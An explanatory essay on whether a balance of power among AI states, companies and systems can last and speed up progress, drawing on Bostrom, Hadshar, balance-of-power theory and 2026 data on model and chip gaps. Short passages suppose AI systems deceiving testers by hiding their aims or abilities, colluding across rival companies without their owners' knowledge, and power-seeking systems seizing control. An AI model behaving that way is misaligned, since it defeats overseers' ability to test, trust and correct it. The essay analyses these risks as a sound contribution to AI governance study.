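# Whether a balance of power among AI actors can last and speed up technological progress

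## The claim and the reasons people give for it

A balance of power among AI actors exists when several states, companies or AI systems have AI of similar strength and each keeps the others from dominating. Some writers on the future of AI hope for such a balance, which they think could last and would speed up technological progress through rivalry. Others expect it to end in war or in rule by whoever gets ahead first, and some of them would prefer a single good authority from the start.

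A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek in China, already compete at or near the frontier, the highest level of AI capability anyone has reached. Chatham House, a London policy institute, says the United States and China are firmly in the lead, with most of the research, investment, computing power and talent, but thinks more countries may become competitive if current trends continue. Several of the companies aim to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task. Whether that would go well depends heavily on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to reliably pursue the goals its makers or users intend.

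A world with one leading power is unipolar, and a world with several is multipolar. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the word "singleton" for the extreme unipolar case. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, one that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A world dictator would qualify, and so would a democratic world republic, a friendly superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart, or a moral code that everyone followed and enforced on everyone else.

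Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes how one AI project might form a singleton. As Katja Grace summarises the argument in *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a project that gets far enough ahead gains a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough technological and general superiority to dominate the world completely. The project may then use that advantage to form a singleton.

### Four premises

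The hopeful claim is that a multipolar world can avoid this fate and advance quickly as well. It rests on four premises:

1. Parity lasts. No actor becomes strong enough to overpower the others, even while AI is improving fast.
2. Parity makes the rivals restrain one another. Each holds back from attacks and reckless moves because the others could answer them.
3. Rivalry speeds up invention. Competing actors produce more new technology than a single actor would.
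4. Safety work keeps pace with rivals who race. Methods for aligning and controlling AI systems improve as fast as the systems do, although every rival is afraid of falling behind.

The following sections test the premises about parity, restraint, rivalry and safety work, in that order. Stability depends on lasting parity and on restraint, and speed depends on rivalry. Safety work matters to both because one catastrophic accident could end the balance and the progress.

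The claim is more demanding than it sounds because all four premises must be true. Someone who gives each premise an 80 percent chance, and treats them as independent, should give the whole claim a chance of 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent. But the premises aren't really independent. Rivals who hold one another back from building dangerous systems make safety work easier but may well slow invention, so evidence for one premise can count against another.

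### The case for several powers

Allison Duettmann (2025) argues in *Multipolar AI is Underrated* that writers have discussed the dangers of a multipolar world at length but neglected those of a unipolar one, which she lists. Duettmann works at the Foresight Institute, which funds decentralised AI projects.

One of them is stagnation. Large institutions drift away from their original mission and stifle innovation, she argues, and she cites institutional review boards, the committees that must approve research on human subjects. That is a single example, and it concerns a much smaller body than a world authority. Bostrom's account of the mechanism is more useful. In a world of many states, a state that stagnates or adopts a ruinous economic system may fall behind its competitors. Some of its people leave, foreign technology seeps in, and the success of other societies gives reformers something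 to point to. Under a bad singleton none of this would happen. On this view competition does not have to make anybody more inventive. It only has to limit how long bad institutions survive. (Bostrom adds that a good singleton could deliberately keep a variety of societies inside itself for the same purpose.)

Duettmann also expects an organisation with ultimate power to become corrupt from within, because people will fight hard for control of it and the fight will favour the ruthless. The same is true, on a smaller scale, of every government and company in a multipolar world, but there other powers outside the organisation can resist the winner.

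Duettmann's point about single points of failure needs a qualification. An authority that keeps all advanced AI in one place is vulnerable to accidents there and is a very attractive target for attack or extortion, but spreading the technology out creates more targets. Suppose that every AI project has a 5 percent chance of a serious security breach in a given year, independently of the others. With five projects, the chance of at least one breach that year is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent, while the chance that all five are breached is roughly one in three million. Five projects are therefore much safer than one if the danger is that everyone loses a system they depend on, but more than four times as dangerous if a single stolen model is enough to cause a catastrophe. Duettmann acknowledges this problem and lists what she calls "small-kills-all" risks among the risks of a multipolar world.

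AI systems might also deceive the people who test them by hiding their aims or abilities. Duettmann thinks a whole ecosystem of developers and users would spend more than a single organisation on red-teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its faults. She has some evidence for this, since the public found problems after many past releases that extensive internal testing had missed. Rival AI systems might also expose one another.

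In *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein turn a similar intuition into a rough calculation. They suppose that each new power-seeking AI system has a 10 percent chance of being aligned with human values. If one system defeats all the others, humanity has about a 10 percent chance of a safe outcome. If a large population of systems survives, then by the law of large numbers about a tenth of them will be aligned, and people may be able to join a coalition with them, much as small states gain influence through alliances. They tentatively prefer the outcome with many systems, but concede that humanity could be a casualty of long wars between them, in which case a single winner might be safer.

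Another difficulty is that the law of large numbers applies here only if the systems succeed or fail more or less independently. Companies that train their models by similar methods are likely to make similar mistakes. In the worst case, all the systems share one flaw and the 10 percent chance applies to the whole population at once, so having many systems doesn't help.

Duettmann gives reasons for wanting a balance but does not predict that one would hold. She says she wants multipolar futures to get more attention and is not trying to convince anyone that they are better or more likely. She lists inherent instability and coordination failures among their risks.

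### The worry about concentrated power

Much of the appeal of a balance comes from fear that power will otherwise be concentrated in a few hands. *Extreme power concentration* (2025), by Rose Hadshar for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, explains this fear in detail. Power today is very unequal, but it is still spread out. No country earns more than a quarter of world income, and no company earns as much as 1 percent. Large projects also need many people to agree to take part. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon employs about 1.5 million. Someone who owned enough capable AI systems could do without most of those workers.

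Hadshar argues that from there a small group might use automated military forces to seize a government. It might also become so rich that governments depended on it for revenue, or interfere with public information until people could no longer see what was happening and organise against it. These routes would reinforce one another. She calls several of them speculative, and she allows that power may stay distributed by default, for instance if automating AI research gives nobody a lasting lead.

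This differs from ordinary worries about tyranny because Hadshar argues that the regime could be permanent. Strikes would have no force if nobody needed the strikers' labour. AI systems could go on enforcing a dictator's wishes indefinitely after the dictator died. And a regime that ruled the whole world would have no foreign enemy. As an example of what a few people with unchecked power can do, Hadshar mentions the Khmer Rouge, who killed about a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979. They lost power when neighbouring Vietnam invaded, which could not happen to a singleton.

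A balance between states would preserve that outside check, but it would do little about the concentration of power within each state and could worsen it. In Hadshar's fictional scenario, an American company automates AI research in 2029, with competitors in China and elsewhere only months behind. The US government, afraid of losing its lead, places all American AI development under a classified council, and by 2035 the executives of the leading companies can steer the council as they like. The president proposes blocking a merger that would strengthen them, but the proposal fails after the council's economic models forecast that China will overtake the United States. The scenario isn't evidence of how likely this is, but it shows how foreign rivalry can supply an excuse for domestic concentration. Anyone who recommends a balance as a protection against tyranny has to account for that possibility.

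### The case for one authority

Bostrom's main argument for a singleton is that it could solve coordination problems that independent powers may be unable to solve. His leading example is arms races, which can end in enormous destruction and are expensive even without a war. His other examples are a race to colonise space that would burn up resources everyone could have shared, and competitive pressures that might slowly shape the future population into something nobody would have chosen. An agency at the top could forbid such races or change the conditions that reward them.

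The argument has force when applied to AI, and Hadshar grants much of it despite her fears. A sole developer would have no competitor pressing it to skimp on safety. War between great powers would be impossible if only one were left, and dangerous technology would be misused less if fewer actors had it. Supporters of a balance need rivals to provide the same benefits through mutual restraint and safety work that continues during a race.

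Bostrom himself raises the objection that if a singleton goes bad, all of civilisation suffers, rather than just the part that suffers when a state does. He also warns that creating a singleton by force could be harmful and dangerous if its opponents have significant power. Duettmann adds that several rivals already have weapons that could destroy civilisation, and that they might strike first if they merely believed one project was about to take over. Much of the risk therefore comes before a singleton exists and can provide any benefits. A peaceful agreement among the existing powers would avoid most of that risk, but it would require them to cooperate, and a singleton seemed attractive because they weren't cooperating.

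A separate argument for concentrating power is based on the spread of weapons, and it depends on whether attack is easier than defence. Suppose that advanced AI makes it cheap to design an engineered disease, or some other weapon that is much easier to use than to stop. Defenders would need protection against every such weapon, in place everywhere before the first attack. Threats of retaliation can work between a few governments with a lot to lose, but they work badly against terrorists, and an attack becomes more likely as more people become able to carry one out. Controls on materials help when a weapon needs something rare, as nuclear bombs need fissile material, but a cheap biological weapon might not. The remaining option is to restrict the most capable AI systems. Somebody must then be strong enough to find secret projects and shut them down, which gets harder as the cost of training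 falls.

If the starting assumption is right, some concentration of power does seem necessary, though it need not go as far as a singleton. Two states could agree to keep everybody else away from the most dangerous systems, enforce this together, and remain rivals in other respects. Many people could also share control of a small number of AI systems, for example if a legislature directed them. But the assumption is open to dispute. Hadshar thinks that regulation, international coordination and technical progress might together manage the risks without a monopoly, and defensive technology might narrow the attacker's advantage.

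### Stability without speed, and speed without stability

People who want a balance may have to choose between two of its promised benefits, resilience and speed. *Resilience via fragmented power* points out that designers who deliberately disperse power usually accept a loss of efficiency. Democracies can be slow and indecisive, and backup computer systems cost money. If dispersed power is often slower, the claim that a balance can be both resilient and fast needs an explanation.

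If two states ran the only AI projects at the frontier, one three months behind the other, they could agree to freeze capability at the leader's current level and have inspectors verify the freeze. The lagging state would catch up, and neither could overpower the other. The arrangement might last for decades, but AI capability would not advance past that level.

Now suppose they abandon the agreement and race. If capability doubles every year, a lag of three months makes the leader 2^(3/12), or about 1.19, times as capable as its rival. If racing shortens the doubling time to one month, the same three-month lag makes the leader 2³, or eight, times as capable. An eightfold advantage may or may not be enough to overpower a state with nuclear weapons, but if it is, fast progress ends the parity between the two states.

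## What a balance of power is and when it counts as stable

People use "balance of power" to mean that neither of the two racing states can overpower the other. They also use it for a separate idea, that something would restore the balance if the leader pulled away.

The term has long been confusing. Richard Cobden, a nineteenth-century British statesman, called the balance of power an "undescribed, indescribable, incomprehensible nothing". In 1953 the political scientist Ernst Haas listed eight definitions of it, according to Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth's *The Balance of Power in World History* (2007), a collection of case studies. The book also cites the US government's 2002 National Security Strategy, which promised to create "a balance of power that favors human freedom" but used the phrase to mean a world dominated by the United States, which most scholars would call an imbalance.

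In its plainest sense, a balance of power is an even distribution of strength, or parity. It can both begin and end by luck.

The phrase can also refer to a policy. A state that sees a rival becoming dangerously strong may build up its own economy and forces or look for allies. Christopher McCallion, in a 2024 explainer for the think tank Defense Priorities, calls these internal and external balancing. Copying the leader's technology is also internal balancing. Kaufman and colleagues count an action as balancing only if it aims to check a state that might dominate the whole system. A country that allied with the leading AI power to get ahead of a neighbour would be doing the opposite, which scholars call bandwagoning.

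Finally, a balance of power can be a self-correcting system in which any state's bid for dominance provokes enough resistance to defeat it. In 1942 the political scientist Quincy Wright described a system in which every state remains convinced that, if it attacked, "it would encounter an invincible combination of the others" (quoted in Niou, Ordeshook and Rose, *The Balance of Power*, 1989). A policy of balancing doesn't guarantee such a system, because states may balance too late or too weakly.

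The claim about AI requires a self-correcting balance, in which parity persists because states, companies or AI systems respond effectively when one of them grows stronger. Such a balance does not necessarily bring peace. Kaufman and colleagues rightly treat the idea that balance prevents war as a separate theory, since war is one way a system can correct itself.

### What has to stay the same

"Stable" is nearly as ambiguous. It may mean that every actor survives, that no major war occurs, or that the ranking of the actors stays the same. In *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability* (1964), the political scientists Karl Deutsch and J. David Singer call a system stable if it is likely that the system keeps its essential characteristics, that no nation becomes dominant, that most members survive, and that no large-scale war occurs.

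Some of these conditions can hold while others fail. Russia, Prussia and Austria divided Poland among themselves in three steps between 1772 and 1795, taking care that none of them gained too much on the others. They did not go to war with one another over it, and the balance among them survived, but Poland ceased to exist as a state. The war between Iran and Iraq from 1980 to 1988 killed hundreds of thousands of people, yet both states survived with the same governments and nearly the same border. The United States overtook Britain as the world's largest economy in the late nineteenth century without a war between them.

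Someone who hopes for a balance among AI powers needs those powers to survive and avoid major war. Their ranking doesn't need to stay fixed. A fixed ranking might even be a bad sign, because it could mean that invention has stopped or that a singleton rules.

A definition of stability must also specify how long the balance has to last. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, an online essay that forecasts how advanced AI will change relations between states, counts a world as multipolar only if no nation gains a decisive strategic advantage before the end of the twenty-first century. That standard is demanding, because even a balance with a 1 percent chance of breaking down each year has only about a 48 percent chance (0.99⁷⁴) of lasting from the end of 2026 to the end of 2100.

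The essay puts the chance of a multipolar outcome at about 25 percent, multiplying a one-third chance that the leading AI project attempts one by a three-quarters chance that the attempt doesn't end in humanity's destruction or disempowerment. Both numbers are personal guesses. The essay also calls rule by a single nation a "stable" outcome, which is correct if the word means only that the ranking no longer changes.

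### One power, two or many

Scholars have argued for decades about how many great powers, or "poles", make a system most stable. Deutsch and Singer favoured many, partly because the number of relationships grows faster than the number of powers. Among *n* powers there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so two powers have one relationship and five have ten. When a state has more possible partners, a single quarrel is less likely to govern everything else it does.

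Their other reason is that with more powers, each has less attention to give any one rival. Suppose each power divides its attention equally among the rest. Each rival then gets all of it in a system of two powers, a quarter in a system of five, and about 17 percent in a system of seven. If a state must devote at least 20 percent of its attention to a rival before it will fight, five powers can still go to war but seven can't. In Deutsch and Singer's model, even a system of many powers eventually destroys itself, though more slowly than a tight contest between two. Writing in 1964, they hoped that a move towards more powers might allow time to find a safer basis for world order.

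The weak point is that more pairs of powers also means more chances for a war to start. If each pair has an independent 1 percent chance of war in a given year, two powers face a 1 percent risk, while five powers, which form ten pairs, face a risk of 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or nearly 10 percent. Five powers are safer than two only if having more powers cuts the risk for each pair below about 0.1 percent. Real states also pay the most attention to whoever frightens them most, rather than dividing it evenly.

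Kenneth Waltz, whose *Theory of International Politics* (1979) became the standard statement of balance-of-power theory, preferred a balance between two powers because each concentrates on the other. Each knows who threatens it and can't leave resistance to somebody else. Since no ally is strong enough to change the balance, both rely on their own efforts, which they can judge better than allies' promises. With several powers, it is harder to foresee who will side with whom, and a state may fail to act because it expects another to do so. Waltz had the Cold War in mind, which is only one case.

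Advanced AI may weaken both arguments about attention. Diplomats and analysts were scarce, so governments had to choose whom to watch. A government with many thousands of capable AI systems could study all its rivals closely at the same time. Adding rivals would then do less to ease tensions, and a world of several powers might be less prone to the miscalculations that worried Waltz.

Wohlforth defended a world with one great power in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999), when the United States was far ahead of every other state. He argued that if the gap is wide enough, no state can hope to challenge the leader, so states stop competing for first place, and the leader is strong enough to manage quarrels among the rest. He also expected the arrangement to last. Allies are much worse than a single state at producing and using power, and the great coalitions of the past had formed against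 land powers in the middle of a continent, such as France and Germany, whereas an ocean separates the United States from its main rivals. He thought the chief danger was that the United States would lose interest.

In *Unrest Assured* (2011), Nuno Monteiro disputes Wohlforth's claim that a world with one great power is peaceful. The absence of a second great power doesn't prevent wars between the leader and much weaker states, and the United States fought long ones in Afghanistan and Iraq. Wohlforth's argument is still a challenge to anyone who recommends a balance among AI powers. If one power can provide stability by itself, the case for having several must depend on something else, such as liberty or faster invention.

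Experts disagree on how many poles there are now. In 2023 Wohlforth and Stephen Brooks wrote that the world was neither bipolar nor multipolar and was not about to become either. A reply that the Cato Institute published the same year called unipolarity "an artifact of the past". Dylan Motin, in *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* (2024), counts three poles: the United States, China and Russia. Governments may find it even harder to agree on who counts as an AI power, since specialists can't settle the count for armies and economies, which they can at least partly observe.

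### How often balancing has failed

Waltz thought that dominance by one state had led to a new balance in every century we know about. Most of the evidence for such claims came from modern Europe, so Kaufman and colleagues gathered eight studies of other places, from the Assyrian empire after 900 BCE to East Asia up to 1900. They report that the outcome "over and over again is hegemony, not balance". They define hegemony as one state effectively controlling the foreign policy of others. They class a system as hierarchical if one state dominates most of it, so Rome's system counts even though Rome never conquered Parthia.

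They identify several reasons why balancing fails. Resistance to a rising power benefits all the other states, including those that contribute nothing, so each is tempted to leave the work to others. Some states join the rising power for a share of the spoils. Others may not recognise the threat in time, or may misjudge which power is the threat and help destroy an old empire, clearing the way for its successor. The rising power can also bribe and divide its opponents. Copying its methods is hard because reforms that strengthen a state usually hurt powerful people inside it, who resist them.

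The eight cases refute the idea that balance is a law of politics, but a failure rate drawn from them would not apply to AI. Modern Europe is the main exception, since no state conquered it for centuries, though many scholars doubt that deliberate balancing was the cause. It may have avoided conquest partly because new powers kept arriving from the edges, first Russia and later the United States.

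Other scholars agree. In a 1995 exchange of letters about an article by the historian Paul Schroeder, one critic accused him of conceptual errors but accepted the evidence that, taken together, "states do not balance". In *The Balance of Power in the Balance* (2009), a review of four books, Daniel Nexon found strong grounds for rejecting the view that balance is the normal condition of international relations.

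Historically, empires grew larger and lasted longer when their rulers found better ways to administer territory and send messages across it. Conquest then added to a state's strength instead of draining it. AI systems that could govern, police and translate at low cost would be a similar administrative improvement, and would remove one of the limits on how much territory a single power can hold.

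### The arithmetic of coalitions

Niou, Ordeshook and Rose wanted to know when a balance of power would hold even if every state calculated perfectly. Their book distinguishes two kinds of stability. A system has system stability when no state can lose its sovereignty. It has resource stability when the distribution of wealth and power can change only because some economies do better than others. *Balance of Power and System Stability*, a later paper that uses the same framework, describes resource stability as a condition in which every state can guarantee both its existence and its current level of resources. Both versions of resource stability rule out states seizing each other's resources but allow some states to outgrow others.

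Suppose, for example, that any coalition with more than half of all resources can defeat the other states and take what they have, that war uses up no resources, and that every state knows how strong the others are. Four states, A, B, C and D, have 40, 35, 20 and 5 percent of the resources.

Any two of the three larger states form a majority. A and B together have 75 percent, A and C have 60, and B and C have 55. C is therefore as useful an ally as A, although it has half the resources. D is useless as an ally because its 5 percent never turns a losing coalition into a winning one. Nobody has a reason to defend it, so the others can absorb it, much as Poland's neighbours absorbed Poland.

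C is in a better position, because B needs it. Suppose A has absorbed D, so that A holds 45 percent, B 35 and C 20, and A proposes to B that they divide C's resources. If they split them equally, A ends with 55 percent and B with 45, and A can then destroy B. B needs at least 15 of C's 20 points to be safe, but if it gets more than 15, A is in danger instead. Unless both trust that B will get exactly 15, which would leave them equal, one of them does better to keep C alive.

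In the original four-state example, suppose A grows from 40 units while B, C and D stay at 35, 20 and 5. Once A passes 50, the total passes 110, so B and C with their 55 units no longer have a majority by themselves. They now need D, which nobody previously had a reason to defend. At 60 units, A is as strong as all the others combined. At about 73 units, it has 55 percent of the total, and no coalition can stop it. Because nobody has seized anything, the system keeps its resource stability until B, C and D lose their security.

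Rapid AI progress could have the same effect if it made one state grow much faster than the rest. The example also suggests that the leading AI powers would be short-sighted to let smaller ones collapse, because a coalition against a runaway leader may need every member it can get.

The weakest assumption is that a majority always wins. A state with 5 percent of the world's resources and nuclear missiles that can survive an attack is very hard to absorb. War is also expensive and harder to fight at a distance, and governments often misjudge one another's strength. Niou and colleagues add war costs, geography, economic growth and preventive war to their theory for this reason. Sudden weakness can also upset the calculation that protected C. Motin, who studied three-power systems in the ancient Mediterranean and in China, argues that when one of three powers declines abruptly, the other two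 have a strong incentive to race each other to seize what is left of it.

### States, companies and AI systems

It is not obvious who counts as an actor in a balance of power over AI. Historians have a similar problem with older systems. Kaufman and colleagues, for example, ask whether Hezbollah after 1990 was an independent actor, a part of the Lebanese state, or a tool of Syria or Iran. Their rule of thumb is to count any organization that acts autonomously in dealings between states, especially one that controls military force. A company such as OpenAI or DeepSeek makes its own commercial decisions, but it has no army and its government could probably compel it to hand over its technology, so it is an independent power only as long as the government allows.

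States can ally by treaty, and a state can lose its independence while still formally existing. If one country's AI gave it control over another's foreign policy, the weaker country might keep its seat at the United Nations, but it would no longer help maintain the balance of power.

Companies are routinely eliminated by bankruptcy or sale to a competitor, and a healthy market can lose several without harm if new ones can enter. Two companies with 35 and 20 percent of the market could merge to counter a leader with 40 percent, although competition law may forbid the merger and also restricts many looser alliances. Courts and police prevent the strongest company from taking the others by force, a protection that states lack. A balance between companies therefore depends on a government stronger than all of them.

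AI systems are harder to count. Copies of one model count as a single actor if they pursue the same aims, but as separate actors if different owners have trained them for opposite aims. AI systems that belong to rival companies might cooperate without their owners' knowledge. An owner can shut down a system that runs only on the owner's computers. But nobody can reliably eliminate an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, once enough people have copies.

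Power can be balanced at one of these levels and concentrated at another. For example, six companies might do all the world's frontier AI work, with three in one country holding 30, 20 and 10 percent of total capability and three in a second country holding 20, 15 and 5 percent. No company is close to a majority. If each government then takes over the companies in its territory, the six actors become two, with 60 and 40 percent. Each government now has a monopoly at home, and under the majority rule of the earlier example, the first country can defeat the second, although nobody's AI has improved. If the totals had been 50 and 50, the takeovers would have left the two states evenly balanced, but each government would still have a monopoly at home.

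The reverse is also possible. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* describes one multipolar future in which the nuclear powers agree to do all frontier AI development in a single complex of data centres, with inspections to ensure nobody builds a secret rival. The states remain in balance because they share control of the project and none can use it against the others. But there is only one superintelligence, so if its makers fail to align it, no system of similar strength exists to oppose it.

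## Whether the leader can pull away from the rest

No such joint project exists in late 2026. Companies in the United States and China compete instead, and their best released models are only months apart. Whether this rough parity can last depends on what makes the gaps shrink or grow, and on how large a lead an actor would need to overpower everyone else.

### How far apart the models are

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines the results of many tests into one score for each model. In its May 2026 scores, OpenAI's best model had about 159 points, the best from Google and Anthropic had between 156 and 157, and Meta's had 155. The margins of error are several points wide, so the order of the four is uncertain. Moonshot, a Chinese company, had the best open-weight model, with just under 152. Since January, the best open-weight models had been 8 points, or about four months, behind the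 best closed models, whose parameters their makers keep private. At that rate, OpenAI was roughly two months ahead of Meta, the lowest-scoring of the four American companies.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag on a different index. For each open-weight model, he found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored as well. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, at a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model. Any single figure therefore depends on when in the release cycle it is measured.

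Open-weight models used to be much further behind closed ones. SemiAnalysis, a firm that researches the chip and AI industries, averaged scores on four tests, scaled so that the best result of each period counted as 100. Meta's Llama 2, from 2023, scored about 40 against 76 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. In December 2024 the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 against 95.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was then seven months old.

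Even so, no Chinese company has taken the lead. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier from 2023 to the end of 2025 came from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Kimi's three-month lag is shorter, but it comes from a different index, so it may not be an improvement.

The measured gap also depends a good deal on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison on 17 benchmarks, puts open models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. This may be because developers tune their models to the tests they know. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, it published 35 results. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counted 30 wins over Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 but only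 12 over the stronger Claude Fable 5. Even those counts probably overstate how well K3 compares, because Moonshot chose which results to publish.

Hacking ability matters more to a balance of power than average ability across all tasks, because states can use it as a weapon. Open-weight models are further behind closed models in hacking than they are on average. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, based that figure on a comparison of earlier closed models with GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model for hacking, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Britain's government AI institute estimated the lag at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

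All these comparisons leave out models that companies keep to themselves. Raschka warns that the leading companies may have reached the scores earlier in private. If the leader uses each new model internally for four months before releasing it, while the follower publishes at once, a visible lag of three months is actually seven. The follower might have unreleased models too, but the company with the most computing power is best able to build models that it doesn't sell, so the comparisons more likely understate the leader's advantage.

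### Who has the computing power

Chips are much less evenly spread than good models. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to estimate that 72 percent of the AI computing power added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including the chips China makes itself. All other countries together got the remaining 18 percent, according to Newsroom America's *TIME Essay Warns AI Race Leaves Most of the World Behind* (2026). The American share of new capacity rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* by the Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026). China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips by number, but many are weaker types.

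An older estimate in Segal, *The AI Balance of Power*, gave the United States 75 percent and China 15 percent in May 2025. It covered the performance of large groups of linked chips, so the difference between that 15 percent and the newer 10 percent doesn't necessarily mean China's share fell.

The imbalance also shows in individual data centres. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reported that China had only three of the world's 60 largest AI data centres in July 2026. Epoch AI estimates that a big data centre in Inner Mongolia that uses chips from the Chinese company Huawei has 7 percent of the capacity of the largest American one.

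Some of China's chip supply is smuggled and hard to count. The US government restricts exports of advanced chips to China. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025. Its middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total supply.

Forecasts of China's computing power differ widely. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1 percent in 2028 if it can't buy foreign memory chips. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that China's share of the world total will grow from 11 percent to around 15 percent by 2031. Both could be right if China imports, rents or smuggles enough chips, or if other Chinese manufacturers do better than Huawei. China doesn't come close to the United States in either forecast.

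In the earlier coalition example, no alliance could stop a state once it had 55 percent of all resources. If computing power were the only resource that mattered, the United States would have passed that point long ago. It can't conquer everyone else, so a state's share of the world's chips is a poor measure of its power by itself.

Chip purchases are also a poor guide to how good a country's models are. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If the United States always bought seven times as much computing power as China and both followed that trend, China would be buying what the United States bought a little over two years earlier. China's models trail by months, so something other than chips must be closing most of the gap.

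### What lets followers keep up

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) looks at how a company with a tenth of the leader's computing power might compete. One way is to learn what the leader has discovered. Researchers gossip, move to other companies and work out from public information how a product was made. Just knowing that something is possible helps rivals decide where to put their effort. After Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months. Several companies built reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, within months of OpenAI's first one, and some used several times less computing power.

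Copying has limits as a way to catch up. A company that understood a new method on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it, while the leader kept advancing. Leaders also copy from followers, especially when the followers publish their weights. And Epoch AI points out that two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), still use much more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs, so they evidently can't learn everything they need from others.

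Followers can also catch up through distillation, which means training their own model to imitate a stronger model's answers to a large number of questions. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with its Claude models. Distillation takes surprisingly little data. About 4 billion tokens, or fragments of words, are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 model, and MiniMax may have taken 100 billion from Claude.

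DeepSeek's experiments measured how much ability smaller models gain by learning from R1. On graduate-level science questions, R1 scored 71.5 percent, a 32-billion-parameter model that learned from it scored 62.1 percent, and a 1.5-billion-parameter one scored 33.8 percent. The drop was smaller on mathematics problems, from 97.3 percent to 94.3 and 83.9. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can reduce the computing power a company needs to develop a broadly capable model severalfold, but probably not tenfold. To develop strong reasoning, a company also seems to need to run its own large-scale training by trial and error.

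Through distillation, which means training on the outputs of the leader's model, a follower can get close to the leader but can't pass it. The leader can cut off those outputs by keeping its best model private or selling access only to customers it trusts. A follower that relies mainly on distillation could then fall behind quickly.

Falling costs help in a more limited way. Models that run on a single consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes a model with nearly 90 times fewer parameters than xAI's Grok 4 that does about as well on several tests, largely because its developers selected the training data carefully. So any given level of ability spreads fast. But the leader can use the same savings to move further ahead, so cheaper AI doesn't by itself bring anyone closer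 to the frontier.

### What lets the leader pull ahead

Computing power helps a company discover new methods as well as train large models. Epoch AI reports that most of an AI company's computing power goes to experiments. A company with more of it can test more ideas at a realistic scale. Some inventions also save proportionally more computing power in larger training runs. The transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, is one of them. A follower with equally clever researchers but less computing power can therefore gain less from the same idea.

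Higher revenue also helps the leaders pull away, because it pays for more chips and better researchers. The six leading Chinese AI companies together earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI. Early-career salaries at the two American companies are around twice those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) adds that companies with closed models may gain an advantage by training continuously on feedback from their users. A company with a popular product would then have an advantage that rivals couldn't copy from its published papers.

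The leader may also widen the gap deliberately. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that AI infrastructure will shape the global balance of power and that democracies have only a short time to pull ahead. American export controls already serve that aim. The balance would correct itself only if other advanced countries resisted, but many of them are American allies and have reasons to side with the United States instead. The head of Zhipu AI has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be growing.

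Leading companies can't keep expanding at their present rate, though. Anthropic and OpenAI have increased their computing power faster than the world as a whole because others held much of the world's supply. Epoch AI expects that once the two companies use most of that supply, total chip production will limit their growth. Investment is already close to $1 trillion a year, so production can't easily speed up. A slowdown would give followers time to catch up if they could get chips, but they would be competing with richer buyers.

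Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Any of these firms could make one AI company much stronger by renting it more chips, which is another way parity between companies might end suddenly.

### When AI does the research

The most serious threat to parity comes from AI systems that improve AI. A leader with the best models and the most chips can run more of the best automated researchers. Epoch AI notes that this could widen its lead in capability even if its lead in computing power stayed the same.

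Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings from its own models.

AI systems can do a large share of research without speeding it up much. If they did 26 percent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. At 90 percent it would go ten times as fast, and at 99 percent, 100 times. Most of the acceleration comes when people have very little left to do. A company that reached 90 percent six months before its rival could do up to five years' worth of research at the old pace in those six months.

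Chip supply may limit how much automated researchers speed up progress. They need chips for their experiments, and a company with ten times as many ideas would not have ten times as many chips to test them on. It could choose its experiments better, but some questions can only be answered by training a large model and waiting for the result. Nobody knows how far good judgement can replace experiments. If it can replace many of them, the leader's advantage compounds. Otherwise, chip supply limits automated researchers as it does human ones, and a rival has a chance to copy the leader's results.

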